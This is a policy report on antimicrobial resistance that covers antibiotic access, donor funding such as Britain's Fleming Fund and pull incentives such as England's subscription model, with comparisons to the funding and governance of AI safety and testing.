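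*Barriers to accessing newer antibiotics* (Singh, Blanco-Arévalo and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 40 doctors, officials, company staff and others from nine Asian countries. Newer antibiotics can cost several times as much as older ones, and their trials often showed only that they were no worse than older ones in patients with milder infections. One doctor from a rich country called resistance "a niche problem". Doctors in poorer countries said they saw resistant infections every day and had few drugs to choose from. Older drugs such as colistin can damage the kidneys and nerves, but because they exist, health ministries feel less urgency about finding something better.

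Mishra and colleagues counted older drugs as well as the newest ones, so doubts about the newest drugs do not explain the shortage they found. Two of the older drugs, tigecycline and colistin, made up 83% of all the courses bought. CIDRAP's *In low-income countries, few patients with highly resistant infections get the antibiotics* quotes one of the researchers, GARDP's Jennifer Cohn, complaining that for years "the dominant narrative has been that antibiotics are being overused". Her complaint is fair for these infections. But the carbapenem resistance that leaves patients needing last-resort drugs comes partly from heavy use of carbapenems, so overuse is also real and is one cause of the shortage.

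### What donors paid for

Three international funds have supported AMR work in poorer countries. One of them, the AMR Multi-Partner Trust Fund, which the Quadripartite organisations run jointly, has supported country projects since 2019. It received tens of millions of dollars in its early years. In 2024 the UN General Assembly set a target of $100 million, from this fund and other sources, to help countries finance their plans. Split among 100 countries, that would be $1 million each, so it can only help start domestic spending.

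The larger Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, awarded $338 million to 37 countries in its first round in 2023, an average of about $9 million each. It pays for general pandemic preparedness, including laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff. AMR work needs all of these, but it is hard to tell how much of the money has helped with resistance specifically.

Britain's Fleming Fund was the largest programme devoted to AMR surveillance. The government launched it in 2015 with £265 million, according to CIDRAP, and later raised the commitment to as much as £475 million for the ten years to March 2026. Split evenly among 22 countries in Africa and Asia, that would be about £2.2 million per country a year, but the real figure was lower because some of the money went to global and regional projects. The fund's *Multi-country technical assistance approach for strengthening AMR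 Surveillance in LMICs* (2026) lists regional projects that included staff training, genome sequencing and outside checks on laboratory quality. Its closing statement, *A proud legacy, a shared future*, reports hundreds of laboratories strengthened and thousands of health professionals trained. Those figures measure activity, and other researchers tried to find out whether national systems improved.

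### Did the Fleming Fund countries improve faster?

*Country governance of antimicrobial resistance (AMR) surveillance* (Drake, Sassoon and colleagues, 2026) compares countries' answers to the TrACSS survey in 2019 and 2024. It scores the answers on 15 topics and calculates how far each country moved, on a scale where going from the lowest grade to the highest counts as 1. It then compares 20 of the 22 Fleming Fund countries with other countries eligible for foreign aid, leaving out the two that did not answer the 2019 survey.

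On surveillance of resistance in people, the Fleming Fund countries improved by 0.11 more than the others (p = 0.046), a little under half a grade on the five-grade scale. They also gained more on using resistance data in decisions about animal health and on national programmes to prevent infection. They showed no advantage on carrying out national action plans, on surveillance in food or on ending growth promotion, none of which was an explicit aim of the fund's work in individual countries.

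Several things weaken the result:

- With 15 topics and a 5% standard, one false positive is likely. Three positive results are more than chance would usually produce, but the topics overlap.
- When the researchers added other explanations, such as health spending, the advantage was no longer statistically significant on any of the three topics. This test was crude, because it recorded only whether a country had improved and not by how much.
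- The comparison countries were, in the researchers' words, a "least-worst" choice. Britain did not pick its partners at random, and two survey rounds cannot show whether those partners were already improving faster.
- Governments grade themselves in TrACSS, and one that receives aid for its laboratories has a reason to report that they have improved. The Fleming Fund also helped pay for the survey, and some of the questions changed between the two rounds.

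One of the researchers works for Itad, the consultancy that evaluated the fund. Itad (2026) announced the paper as evidence of a "transformative effect", but the paper says the effects may not look transformative. The modest reading is more believable. A programme that equips laboratories and trains their staff very probably leaves a country with better laboratories, but it is less certain that ministries then act on the results. In its 2023 evaluation, Itad confirmed that officials were reviewing the data but struggled to find decisions that had changed because of it.

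The wider results are more encouraging than most writing on the subject suggests. Countries overall showed clear progress on only four of the 15 topics, but most of the improvement came from poorer countries, which narrowed the gap with rich ones, partly because rich countries had less room to improve. South-East Asia made some of the strongest gains.

### The fund closes

In September 2025 a British health minister, Baroness Merron, confirmed that the Fleming Fund would end with its current grants by March 2026. The government was cutting foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for defence and security, according to the written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Fleming Fund* (2025). The programme has since closed. Its staff spent the last year visiting partner countries to discuss what could continue.

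The cut to British aid comes to roughly £6 billion a year, and the Fleming Fund cost less than 1% of that. By the weakest-link reasoning, the fund was a kind of security spending, since resistant bacteria that go undetected abroad eventually reach British hospitals. Ministers did not treat it that way because of their incentives. Suppose a laboratory programme costs 10 and is worth 3 to each of ten rich countries. The total benefit is 30, but a country that pays for the programme alone loses 7. Helping the weakest link therefore creates a free-rider problem among rich countries, which is easy to miss when considering only one rich country and one poor one.

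Other donors were cutting aid at the same time. *Funding Cuts Push Global Health Partnerships Toward Local Ownership* (Grossi, 2026) describes a conference session on the dismantling of the US aid agency USAID, the American exit from WHO and budget cuts in Europe. Nigeria's delegate told the World Health Assembly that official aid had fallen by about 23% in 2025, the largest yearly fall on record. Jeremy Knox of Wellcome, a British health charity, expected African and Asian countries to feel the cuts most.

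### Plans without budgets

Domestic money has not replaced aid, since only 10% of countries had dedicated domestic funding for their plans in 2024. Ministers are due to meet in Abuja from 6 to 8 December 2026. Fletcher reports that their draft agreement also puts the share of adequately financed plans at about 10%, and would have governments include AMR in their routine budgets.

*Governance of antimicrobial resistance in Central Africa (2015–2025)* (Kamsu, Djuikoue and colleagues, 2026) reviews policy in eight countries, six of which had plans. Cameroon, the best documented, involves seven ministries in its plan but has no budget line for it. Foreign partners have paid for much of the work, so the withdrawal of one contractor and doubts about American support put it at risk. Cameroon set up 17 surveillance sites, and a 2021 evaluation found that 98.9% of the expected reports were complete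 but rated overall data quality at 11%. Only half of the staff had received training. In Chad, laboratories ran short of the chemicals needed for testing. Laboratories need continued funding for supplies and staff after a donor has bought the equipment.

The plans' cost estimates are hard to trust. Gabon put its five-year plan at $28.5 million, or more than $2 per person a year. Chad, which is poorer and has about eight times as many people, put its four-year plan at $2.4 million, or about three cents per person a year. Chad's needs per person are surely not 70 times smaller. Its planners may have budgeted for what they thought they could raise. Chad's previous plan was underfunded.

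The Republic of Congo had no plan when Kamsu and colleagues did their review, yet in 2024 it opened eight surveillance sites with standard procedures. It still lacked a central database, but so did some countries with plans. This supports the suspicion, raised by the weak evidence on plans elsewhere, that money and staff matter more than having a plan.

Outsiders can seldom tell how much a government spends. Harant (2022), in *Assessing transparency and accountability of national action plans on antimicrobial resistance*, searched government websites and Google in 2020 for information on 15 English-speaking African countries. Eleven had published their plans. Only Nigeria had published how much money it had set aside, and only South Africa had published regular progress reports, as slides. Some of the others may have had budgets that they did not publish online. For Ethiopia, Kenya, Tanzania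 and Uganda, the fullest progress reports came from a USAID programme and covered only the work that USAID paid for, and the public can lose this kind of information when the donor leaves.

### The dispute over technology transfer

Countries that cannot rely on donors have a stronger reason to make drugs and tests themselves. This issue held up the new Global Action Plan. The draft that went to WHO's Executive Board in February 2026 said that companies should transfer technology (patents, data and manufacturing know-how) on "voluntary and mutually agreed" terms. Brazil, Colombia and Indonesia objected, and the board postponed the decision.

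The plan is not binding, so the three countries were mainly worried about precedent. World Trade Organization rules allow a government to issue a compulsory licence, which lets a local company make a patented drug without the patent holder's consent. Campaigners feared that a WHO text mentioning only voluntary transfer would make such licences look illegitimate. Governments were also disputing the same point in talks on sharing the benefits of pathogen samples under the WHO Pandemic Agreement.

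The World Health Assembly adopted the plan in May with compromise wording that promotes technology transfer "respecting international and national rules", which leaves room for compulsory licences. Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group that had opposed the draft, declared victory. Britain and Germany then told the Assembly that they would interpret the wording as voluntary transfer on agreed terms, and the drug industry's association asked governments to keep to that principle. Each side can therefore claim the plan supports it, and the disagreement will return the first time a government overrides a patent on an antibiotic.

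How much patents matter to patients depends on the drug. Tigecycline and colistin are old drugs that generic manufacturers already sell, yet the eight countries bought far too few courses of both, so patents cannot be the main obstacle. Patents matter more for newer drugs such as ceftazidime–avibactam, of which the eight countries together bought 865 courses. A compulsory licence would not supply the know-how to make such a drug, the laboratory to identify the patients who need it, or the money to pay for it. Only the original maker's cooperation can provide the know-how, which gives the industry's position some force. But a company has less reason to cooperate if it knows no government will override its patent.

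### Countries that use AI they cannot test

Most countries use AI models built by companies elsewhere, mainly in the United States and China. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, published an assessment of how prepared 24 governments are to govern such systems. Its researchers looked for public evidence available by the end of August 2026 on 22 indicators, including laws, safety tests, incident reports and international cooperation.

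The pattern resembles that in AMR, where plans are common but laboratories are scarce. About two-thirds of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for setting AI standards, and more than half had them for laws and for a dedicated regulator. Fewer than 40% had them for adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. About a fifth could impose and check limits on how companies deploy a system. Rich countries scored well above the rest, and poorer ones were weakest in technical testing and in assigning responsibilities.

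The sample provides little evidence about the poorest countries. Thirteen of its 24 countries are rich, and only Egypt, Ethiopia and India are low- or lower-middle-income. India also has a large software industry. The researchers chose countries partly because they could find information about them, which probably excluded those with the least to report. Staff of AI companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, also contributed to the report. However, outsiders did the scoring, unlike in TrACSS.

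Countries that want to do more get little support, and nothing on the scale of the Fleming Fund exists for AI testing. An international network of government testing bodies, with Kenya among its founding members, has run joint tests of AI agents. In 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on building AI capacity. The World Internet Conference proposes cheap public tools, materials in local languages, regional training and long-term technical help, but has attached no budget. The proposal would judge success by whether people keep using and updating the tools, which is a sensible measure after Cameroon's experience.

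A poor country needs less help with testing AI models than with tracking drug resistance. Resistance differs from one city to the next, so a laboratory in London cannot tell a doctor in Nairobi which drug will work. A hosted AI model is largely the same everywhere, so if Britain's AI Security Institute finds a dangerous ability in one, Kenya can use the result without repeating the work. A poorer country mostly has to test what varies locally, such as how the model answers in Swahili, how local companies have adapted it, and how people use it. Those tests depend more on speakers of the language and people who know the local health service or school system than on large computers.

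A regulator in a small market may know about a fault and still be unable to get it corrected, because the company may ignore the regulator or withdraw from the country. Countries could bargain together, much as Singh and colleagues propose that Asian governments should buy antibiotics together.

### Where the weakest-link reasoning fails

The argument for funding AMR laboratories abroad is that a resistant strain can emerge in any country and spread to others. The equivalent argument for AI would be that a country without regulators endangers other countries, though how well this holds depends on the kind of harm.

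The self-protection argument for helping poorer countries mostly fails for harms from the mass use of AI. If Ethiopia cannot supervise companion chatbots, the people who suffer are mainly Ethiopians, and French teenagers are no worse off. Donors would then be helping Ethiopia more out of fairness than self-protection, and fairness is a weaker motive, as the end of the Fleming Fund suggests. The few companies where the harm begins could correct it for everyone at once, but they could also limit a safeguard to the countries that demand it. A small country could cheaply require companies to offer its residents every protection they already provide in the European Union. It would not need its own laboratory, though it would need some way to check that companies comply.

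With open-weight models, the weak link is usually a well-funded developer, and training officials in Chad would not affect its decision to release a model. A ban on release would affect Chad, though, since an open model may be the only one that a local hospital or start-up can afford to adapt. Like limits on access to antibiotics, but to a lesser degree, limits on release deny something useful to people who had no part in causing the risk. A government that proposes such limits should first work out what those people would use instead.

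The reasoning works better for what people do with a model after release. Fraudsters who run a modified model need servers, payment accounts and somewhere to work, and they will look for places where the police are weak or corrupt. Because their victims may live anywhere, a rich country protects its own citizens by paying for investigators abroad, much as it would by paying for a laboratory.

Well-resourced institutions can often protect themselves from AI agents. A stock exchange or online marketplace can refuse agents that do not identify themselves, wherever they come from, whereas a hospital cannot keep out bacteria this way. Cyberattacks are an exception, because an agent can take over poorly protected computers in one country and use them to attack another. The owners of those computers may not have the skills to notice. Aid for basic computer security would reduce the risk of such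 attacks for everyone.

When employers replace workers with AI, the harm can start in rich countries and fall on poorer ones, which is the reverse of the weakest-link pattern. If American and European companies hand customer service over to AI, call-centre workers in the Philippines lose their jobs however well their own government regulates AI. The Philippine government can retrain or support them, and outside money could help with both. But the government has no say in the companies' decisions, and training its regulators would not change that.

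## Paying for protections the market does not supply

Donors cannot buy a drug that no company makes, and companies are giving up on new antibiotics even in countries that can pay for them.

A good new antibiotic tends to lose money because doctors rightly use it sparingly. Hospitals keep it for patients whom older drugs fail, since each use favours resistant bacteria. Those patients take it for a week or two, whereas someone with high blood pressure may take tablets for life. Cheap generics still cure most infections. Sales therefore stay low while the drug is under patent. By the time resistance has made it essential, the patent may have expired and generic manufacturers may be selling it.

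Achaogen, a Californian company, won FDA approval in June 2018 for plazomicin, an antibiotic for complicated urinary infections. The drug earned $800,000 between its launch in July and the end of the year, according to BioCentury's *Achaogen files for bankruptcy amid continued headwinds for antibiotic developers*. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Antibiotics biotech hits the wall in difficult times for market* (2019) reports that the company had a net loss of $186 million for 2018. Achaogen filed for bankruptcy in April 2019.

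Restraint was not the only reason, since plazomicin was approved for only one kind of infection and hospitals could choose rival drugs. CIDRAP's *Papers highlight challenges, solutions in developing antibiotics* gives estimated sales for two of these rivals in the year to January 2019: $92.7 million for ceftazidime–avibactam and $7.9 million for meropenem–vaborbactam. Even ceftazidime–avibactam's sales for that year would have covered only about half of Achaogen's loss for one year.

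Large companies can bear such losses for longer. Even so, Merck has stopped US sales of Recarbrio, an antibiotic the FDA approved in 2019. In CIDRAP's *Merck pulls antibiotic from US market*, Henry Skinner, head of the AMR Action Fund, which invests in antibiotic companies, blames a market in which new drugs go largely unused and earn little. Brad Spellberg, chief medical officer of a Los Angeles hospital, thinks Recarbrio barely differed from its competitors and says it "was never going to be used". If Spellberg is right, the market worked in this case. A scheme that supported every antibiotic with poor sales would also support those doctors do not need, so somebody has to judge which are worth having.

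### Grants and pull incentives

Grants pay for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed. CARB-X, a funder based at Boston University, supports the early stages of drug development. In December 2026, it announced $1.4 million for Blacksmith Medicines to study a treatment for drug-resistant diarrhoeal infections (CARB-X, 2026). Two weeks earlier, the Novo Nordisk Foundation had promised CARB-X $60 million over four years. GARDP, the non-profit behind the study of untreated infections in the previous section, works on later trials and on getting drugs to patients. GARDP's *AMR is BIG. Our response is BIGGER* (2026) lists projects on gonorrhoea and on sepsis in newborns.

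Most candidate drugs fail, so it helps to share the cost of failure. But grants don't increase what a company earns from a drug that succeeds. Achaogen developed plazomicin with help from US government funding and still went bankrupt.

A pull incentive is paid only for a successful product and can be a prize or a commitment to buy. In 2009, for example, several governments and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The payer spends nothing if companies fail, but the promise has to be large enough to justify years of risk, and companies have to believe that the payer will keep it.

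### Why a fixed fee makes restraint affordable

The most discussed pull incentive for antibiotics is a subscription, in which a health service pays a fixed yearly fee regardless of how much of the drug it uses.

Suppose hospitals pay £5,000 for a course of an antibiotic that costs £500 to make, and the company spends another £8 million a year on its factory, trials and repaying investors. Hospitals would use 400 courses a year if they prescribed carefully and 2,000 if they did not. The alternative is a fixed annual fee of £10 million, one of the levels in England's scheme.

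| Courses used in a year | Company's profit if paid per course | Company's profit with a £10 million fee |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | −£6.2 million | £1.8 million |
| 2,000 | £1.0 million | £1.0 million |

When hospitals pay per course, each additional course adds £4,500 to the company's profit, so careful prescribing costs the company £7.2 million a year. With the fee, each additional course costs the company £500, so careful prescribing saves it £0.8 million. The health service pays £8 million more for the 400 courses than it would if it paid per course. In return, the company can afford to keep making a drug that doctors rarely use.

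Raising the price does not solve the problem. At £25,000 a course, 400 courses would also bring in £10 million, but the company would gain £24,500 from each extra course it sold, and hospitals might withhold the drug from patients who need it.

Under England's scheme, hospitals still pay for the drug, but the company has no financial reason to sell more of it. Hospitals buy the drug at an agreed invoice price, and NHS England, which runs the health service, subtracts those purchases from the company's fee. In the example, hospitals would pay £2 million for 400 courses and NHS England would pay the remaining £8 million. The Pharmaceutical Journal reports that, under the guidance, the invoice price should be low enough not to deter proper use and high enough not to encourage careless use. Companies must also stop tying their sales staff's pay to antimicrobial sales.

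### What England's pilot bought

The pilot chose two drugs in 2020, Pfizer's ceftazidime–avibactam and Shionogi's cefiderocol, and began paying for them in July 2022. Each company could receive at most £10 million a year. This cap represented England's "fair share" of a worldwide incentive, according to *Lessons learnt from the UK project to test new models* by NICE, the body that judges whether treatments are worth their price to the health service. The project team took published estimates of the global payment needed and scaled them down to England's share of the world drug market.

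NICE valued the drugs separately. Its usual method counts benefits to the people who take a medicine, but an antibiotic also protects others. It reduces the spread of infection, makes surgery and chemotherapy safer, lets doctors spare other antibiotics and provides a backup for when those fail. NICE tried to express all this in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. At £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year, the £10 million annual cap corresponds to 500 of them, and NICE's estimates for both drugs exceeded the cap.

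These estimates are shaky. NICE had no suitable patient data on multidrug-resistant infections, so its modellers used laboratory tests of how well each drug slowed bacteria and asked experts to help link the results to patient outcomes. The committee then added a figure for benefits the model had missed. Drug companies could read the result as proof that they were underpaid, and taxpayers could be reassured that the cap left room for error.

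About 1,700 patients a year were eligible for the two drugs, according to The Pharmacist, so the maximum cost was nearly £12,000 per eligible patient. The pilot could not show whether such fees lead to new antibiotics, because companies had already developed both drugs. Doctors also did not have to complete the forms meant to record why they prescribed the drugs, which made it harder to check whether they were using them sparingly.

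### The full scheme

For the permanent, UK-wide version, NICE's panel will score drugs on a points scale instead of modelling each one in detail. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* sets these fees for England, and the other UK nations set their own:

| Share of maximum score | Category | Yearly fee |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | Breakthrough | £20 million |
| 70–79% | Critical | £15 million |
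| 60–69% | Priority | £10 million |
| 50–59% | Important | £5 million |

A drug that scores below 50% gets no contract, to avoid paying for drugs that add nothing. The yearly budget is £100 million, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m* (2024). That would cover five breakthrough drugs or twenty in the lowest category.

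No contract under the new scheme has started yet. NHS England's tender notice (2024) planned for contracts to start on 1 April 2026, but in June 2026 a health minister told Parliament that they would probably begin in the first quarter of 2027 (Parallel Parliament, *Antimicrobials*, 2026). That would be almost eight years after the government committed to testing the idea.

### The PASTEUR Act and the shrinking pipeline

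The United States is the largest drug market, so its absence matters most. The PASTEUR Act would create federal subscriptions for new antibiotics and antifungals of $75 million to $300 million a year per drug, according to the AMR Action Fund. CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development* reports that members of Congress first introduced the bill in 2020 and have reintroduced it since, but it has never had a floor vote. The latest House version went to committee in February 2026 and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

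Senator Bennet's office (2026) puts the bill's cost at $6 billion. That would pay for ten-year contracts for two drugs at the highest fee or eight at the lowest.

The European Union has gone further, adopting a reform of its drug laws on 25 November 2026 that includes two pull incentives (German Center for Infection Research, *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted*, 2026). One is a voluntary subscription scheme for member states. The other is a voucher that lets the maker of a priority antibiotic keep competitors away from a different medicine for longer. The voucher could be worth far more than a British fee if that medicine sells well, but the health systems and patients waiting for a cheaper version would bear the cost.

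Meanwhile, companies are developing fewer drugs. The 2026 AMR Benchmark, by the non-profit Access to Medicine Foundation, assessed 25 companies: seven large research-based companies, ten generic manufacturers and eight small or medium-sized developers. The large companies had 60 projects in development, down from 92 in 2021 (Euronews, 2026). The benchmark also identified seven innovative projects in late-stage development (Access to Medicine Foundation, 2026). GSK, Otsuka and Shionogi are developing three of them, and smaller companies are developing the other four. The eight small or medium-sized developers had almost a quarter of all projects, although they are the companies most at risk of going bankrupt, as Achaogen did.

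This decline does not show that subscriptions fail, because an antibiotic can take more than a decade to develop and England started paying for subscriptions only in 2022. But there is also no evidence yet that subscriptions have led to a new drug.

### Objections to paying for antibiotics this way

The fees can look like payment for nothing, since the health service in the example above pays £25,000 for each of the 400 patients treated. Supporters reply that it is buying availability, as it does when it staffs an emergency department overnight. This argument depends on strict supply terms, and England's contract requires companies to guarantee supply. But if an outbreak meant that hospitals needed 3,000 courses, the company would earn £10 million instead of the £15 million it would have made by charging per course, so some participants in NICE's workshops wanted special terms for such emergencies.

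Another objection is that England's payments are too small to change any company's plans. If England accounts for 3% of the world drug market, £10 million a year is its fair share of a worldwide payment of about £330 million. A company that receives only England's share has little reason to start a research programme. Each country can wait for the others to pay, which is the volunteer's dilemma again. The only good reply is that more countries should join. The EU reform makes that easier but doesn't require it.

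Companies also have to trust the payer for years. English contracts run for three years at first, with extensions up to fifteen. The NHS may lower a drug's fee or end the contract if the drug becomes less valuable. The workshop participants also warned that changing the eligibility rules would penalise companies that had spent years developing a drug to meet the old ones.

None of this helps patients in Kenya get the drugs. England's fee secures supply for English hospitals, and the Benchmark found that only two companies, Innoviva and Otsuka, had detailed plans for getting their products to poorer countries. Governments could make such plans a condition of the fee. GARDP already has a project to widen access to cefiderocol, one of the two drugs in England's pilot.

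### AI safety work that nobody has to buy

In AI, the market may supply too little safety research, independent testing and defensive software, because their benefits reach people who do not pay for them. Companies that earn more when people use their products more may also show too little restraint, which is a separate problem that needs a different kind of payment.

Funders have mostly supported AI safety work through grants. In 2023 four companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several philanthropists announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. Britain's AI Security Institute opened a £15 million research programme on controlling advanced AI in 2025. Like CARB-X's funding, these grants support attempts to develop protections, but someone else has to pay to use the results.

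Prizes have worked for one kind of defensive tool. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition for AI systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software, and in August 2025 it awarded $4 million to the winning team. The finalists agreed to release their systems for anyone to use. The organisers had planted flaws in the software, so they could count how many each system found and fixed. There is no comparable way to score whether an AI model has sound aims, or whether thousands of agents will behave well together in a market.

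A purchase commitment could help with some diffuse harms. For example, governments might promise to buy a tool that recognises AI-written text if its error rate stayed below a set level on samples its makers had never seen, and then give it to forums such as Stack Overflow. Unlike an antibiotic, the tool would cost almost nothing to copy, so nobody would need to ration it. But people would learn to disguise their text, as bacteria evolve to survive a drug, and after a one-off payment nobody would have a reason to keep the tool up to date. A yearly fee with performance terms, like England's for antibiotics, would work better.

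Public money is harder to justify for work that large developers could buy themselves. Achaogen could not afford to keep a useful drug on the market, but a developer with billions in revenue can afford to have its models tested. In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, who would compete for their business. Illinois's audit law already makes developers pay for a similar service. Public funds would do more good if spent on things no single company has a duty to provide, such as research on how AI agents interact or tools for schools and small forums.

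### Paying an AI developer for restraint

In the example of 100 users, the supplier earned 100 by leaving the harmful setting on, and the users together lost 500. Suppose the users instead paid the supplier a fixed 100 whichever setting it chose. The supplier would no longer gain from the harmful setting, and with that setting off the users would be 400 better off than before. In principle, this would apply England's subscription model to AI. No government seems to have offered a developer such a deal, and several features of the industry would make it difficult.

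A national health service buys almost all of a country's last-resort antibiotics, so one payer can replace all of the maker's income from sales there. But an AI developer sells to millions of people and companies. If restraint reduced a developer's yearly revenue of $10 billion by 5%, replacing the lost income would cost $500 million a year, several times NHS England's budget for antibiotic subscriptions.

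Even then, a fee might not separate income from use. Many people already pay a flat monthly price for a chatbot, so an extra hour of conversation brings in no more money and uses some of the company's computing power. But while a drug maker gains little if patients become attached to its antibiotic, a chatbot company benefits from attached users because they renew their subscriptions and recommend the product. Free services can also show them advertisements, and investors value growth in the number of users.

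In England, doctors limit antibiotic use, and the fee only ensures that the drug company does not lose out as a result. Nobody prescribes conversations with a chatbot, so under a similar scheme the developer would have to limit its own users, and someone would have to check that it did. Most chatbot use is probably harmless or good, and a developer with a guaranteed income would have less reason to serve those users well. A health service can tell whether a drug has arrived, but it is much harder to write a contract that distinguishes a chatbot designed to avoid dependence from one that is merely worse. Users could also switch to a rival that had not accepted a fee.

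Fixed fees would fit better where one public body is the buyer. A school system could pay a set amount each year for a tutoring chatbot, however many hours pupils spend on it. It could also copy the English rule on sales staff by forbidding bonuses tied to time spent in the app. The company would still want the contract renewed, so the school system should base renewal on what pupils learn.

Governments could also pay a fee to the developer of a model with a dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in other people's software. In return, the developer would restrict the model to vetted defenders instead of selling it widely. This would be similar to paying to keep an antibiotic in reserve, but it would work only until a rival released an equally capable model.

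In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits that reached an extraordinary share of the world economy. This might reduce the reward for racing ahead, but it would not affect a companion app with ordinary profits.

For such an app, a charge on harmful use is the more natural remedy, since the company is not short of money. In the example of 100 users, a charge slightly above 1 per use was enough to make the supplier turn off the harmful setting, and the users would not have to make the fixed payment of 100. But the authorities would have to know which uses to charge for, and they do not yet know this for companionship.

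Fees and charges based on use would not reach someone running an open-weight model at home, because the original developer does not earn from that use or see it. A government could instead pay a developer not to release the model, but this would reward whoever could most credibly threaten to release one.

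## International bodies, scientific panels and treaty proposals

England's fixed fees for new antibiotics cover its share of their value to the world, but nobody can make other countries pay theirs. Governments have set up several international bodies to deal with this kind of failure. These bodies cannot give governments orders, so they rely on advice, meetings and publicity.

### Four organisations and One Health

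The Quadripartite follows an approach called One Health, which treats the health of people, animals and the environment as one subject. The *mcr-1* gene is a good argument for this approach because researchers found it in pigs, patients and rivers, which are usually the responsibility of three different ministries.

Health ministers still steer WHO, agriculture ministers FAO, chief vets WOAH and environment ministers UNEP. After the World Health Assembly adopted the first Global Action Plan in 2015, FAO and WOAH each had to endorse it at its own meeting. A joint secretariat now coordinates the four organisations, but no single meeting of governments oversees them all.

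Two other bodies work alongside them. The Global Leaders Group presses governments to act. Its members are serving and former heads of state, ministers and senior officials, who take part as individuals. The AMR Multi-Stakeholder Partnership Platform is a voluntary forum that includes around 50 research groups and 100 civil society organisations, according to a 2025 publication by Global Strategy Lab, a Canadian research group, and ESCMID, a European society of infection specialists. Ministers also hold their own conferences, which began in the Netherlands in 2014.

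ReAct's *From dialogue to progress* (2026), a brief by a network that campaigns on antibiotic resistance, describes the international system as fragmented, with unclear mandates and gaps in accountability. For example, the leaders' group and the ministers' conferences both review progress, but neither can do much when progress is lacking. Fletcher also reported in October 2026 that the UN organisations in charge were facing budget cuts and questions about leadership.

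One advantage of the conferences over the UN General Assembly is that governments can go ahead without waiting for everyone. At Muscat in 2022, 47 countries supported the first global antimicrobial use targets with deadlines, including a cut of at least 30% in farm use by 2030. An early draft of the 2024 UN declaration included a 30% figure, but in the version all governments accepted, they promised only to reduce farm use "meaningfully".

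### Why the environment stayed weak

WHO, FAO and WOAH agreed in 2010 to work together on health risks that people and animals share. UNEP, the UN's environment agency, did not formally join them until 2022, after doctors and vets had shaped the arrangement.

The environmental side also has less evidence to support its funding requests. Health officials can cite deaths and agriculture officials can cite drug sales, but nobody has a comparable estimate of deaths from resistant bacteria in rivers or soil. Resistance genes existed in soil long before medicine, so finding one in a river does not prove that anyone polluted it.

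Drug factories and towns also have weak incentives to clean their wastewater, because they pay the full cost while most of the benefit goes to people downstream. WHO did not publish the first international guidance on antibiotic waste from factories until September 2024, and companies are not required to follow it.

### Eighteen mismatches

A group of political scientists asked whether the institutions that deal with AMR suit the biology of the problem. They counted seven overlapping sets of international rules and organisations, covering health security, humanitarian medicine, animal health, agriculture, trade, development and the environment. Comparing these with how resistance arises and spreads, they found 18 mismatches of four kinds. Earlier sections contain examples of each:

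- **Spatial:** the institution covers a smaller area than the problem. British officials in the 1960s could regulate hospitals and feed, but they had no power over the calf dealer who was spreading Type 29.
- **Temporal:** the institution works on a shorter timescale. Bacteria will go on evolving, while the Fleming Fund lasted about ten years.
- **Threshold:** a problem gets worse gradually until a treatment stops being safe to use, and no one has agreed on when to act. The American 5% rule for gonorrhoea is a rare exception.
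- **Cascading:** a change in one place sets off changes elsewhere. In Danish pigs, vancomycin resistance persisted because farmers were still using a different drug.

The list helps identify gaps, but the number 18 depends on how finely the researchers divided the problem, and it does not show which gaps cause the most deaths. A perfect fit would also require an institution with authority over hospitals, farms and sewers in every country, which governments are not going to create. A more realistic remedy is for somebody to look across all the sectors and report the gaps.

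### The long road to an evidence panel

In 2014 the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse and Jeremy Farrar, then head of Wellcome, called in *Nature* for an AMR panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A UN coordination group recommended one in 2019, along with the leaders' group and the stakeholder platform, according to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Independent Panel for Evidence for Action against AMR (IPEA)*. The other two bodies existed by the end of 2022. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the Quadripartite to set up the panel in 2025.

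The organisers planned to launch it on 10 December 2025, at a UN environment meeting in Nairobi. Governments were still arguing about its design, and that day the Quadripartite instead held an event to "advance discussions". The launch came a year later, on 7 December 2026, at the ministers' conference in Abuja.

The panel still has no members. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), WHO's chief scientist, Sylvie Briand, said an open call would follow for 30 experts, who will serve as individuals and must disclose conflicts of interest. UNEP will host the secretariat in Nairobi and hopes the panel will hold its first plenary in 2027. Global Strategy Lab and ESCMID had suggested assessments every two years, with a combined report in time for the UN meeting on AMR in 2029. On that schedule, governments would get the panel's main findings about a year before the deadline for cutting AMR deaths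 by 10%.

The panel could still settle questions that have slowed governments down. Global Strategy Lab and ESCMID propose that it start with a quick review of how countries make and use antibiotics, and estimate the best level of use for each country where possible. Without such estimates, nobody can say which countries use too much or too little, or how to divide a global target among them.

### What the designers took from the climate panel

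*Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025) draws on interviews and years of research into how the climate panel works. The IPCC's volunteer scientists assess published work and do no new research for it. The 195 governments that supervise the process decide which reports to commission, elect the 40 experts who lead the work, nominate authors, comment on drafts and approve each summary line by line.

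The IPCC's approval process is slow, and governments have used it to reword or remove passages. But a government that has approved a sentence finds it hard to dispute the science later. Governments also used the IPCC's first assessment, published in 1990, as a basis for negotiating the UN climate convention, which they agreed in 1992.

The two main lessons Hughes and colleagues draw are that the people who have to act on a report should help to shape it, and that poor countries need practical support to take part. The IPCC uses a trust fund to pay for travel by delegates and experts from developing countries, and a scientist from a developing country co-chairs each of its working groups. Hughes and colleagues warn that most of the research the panel assesses may still come from rich countries.

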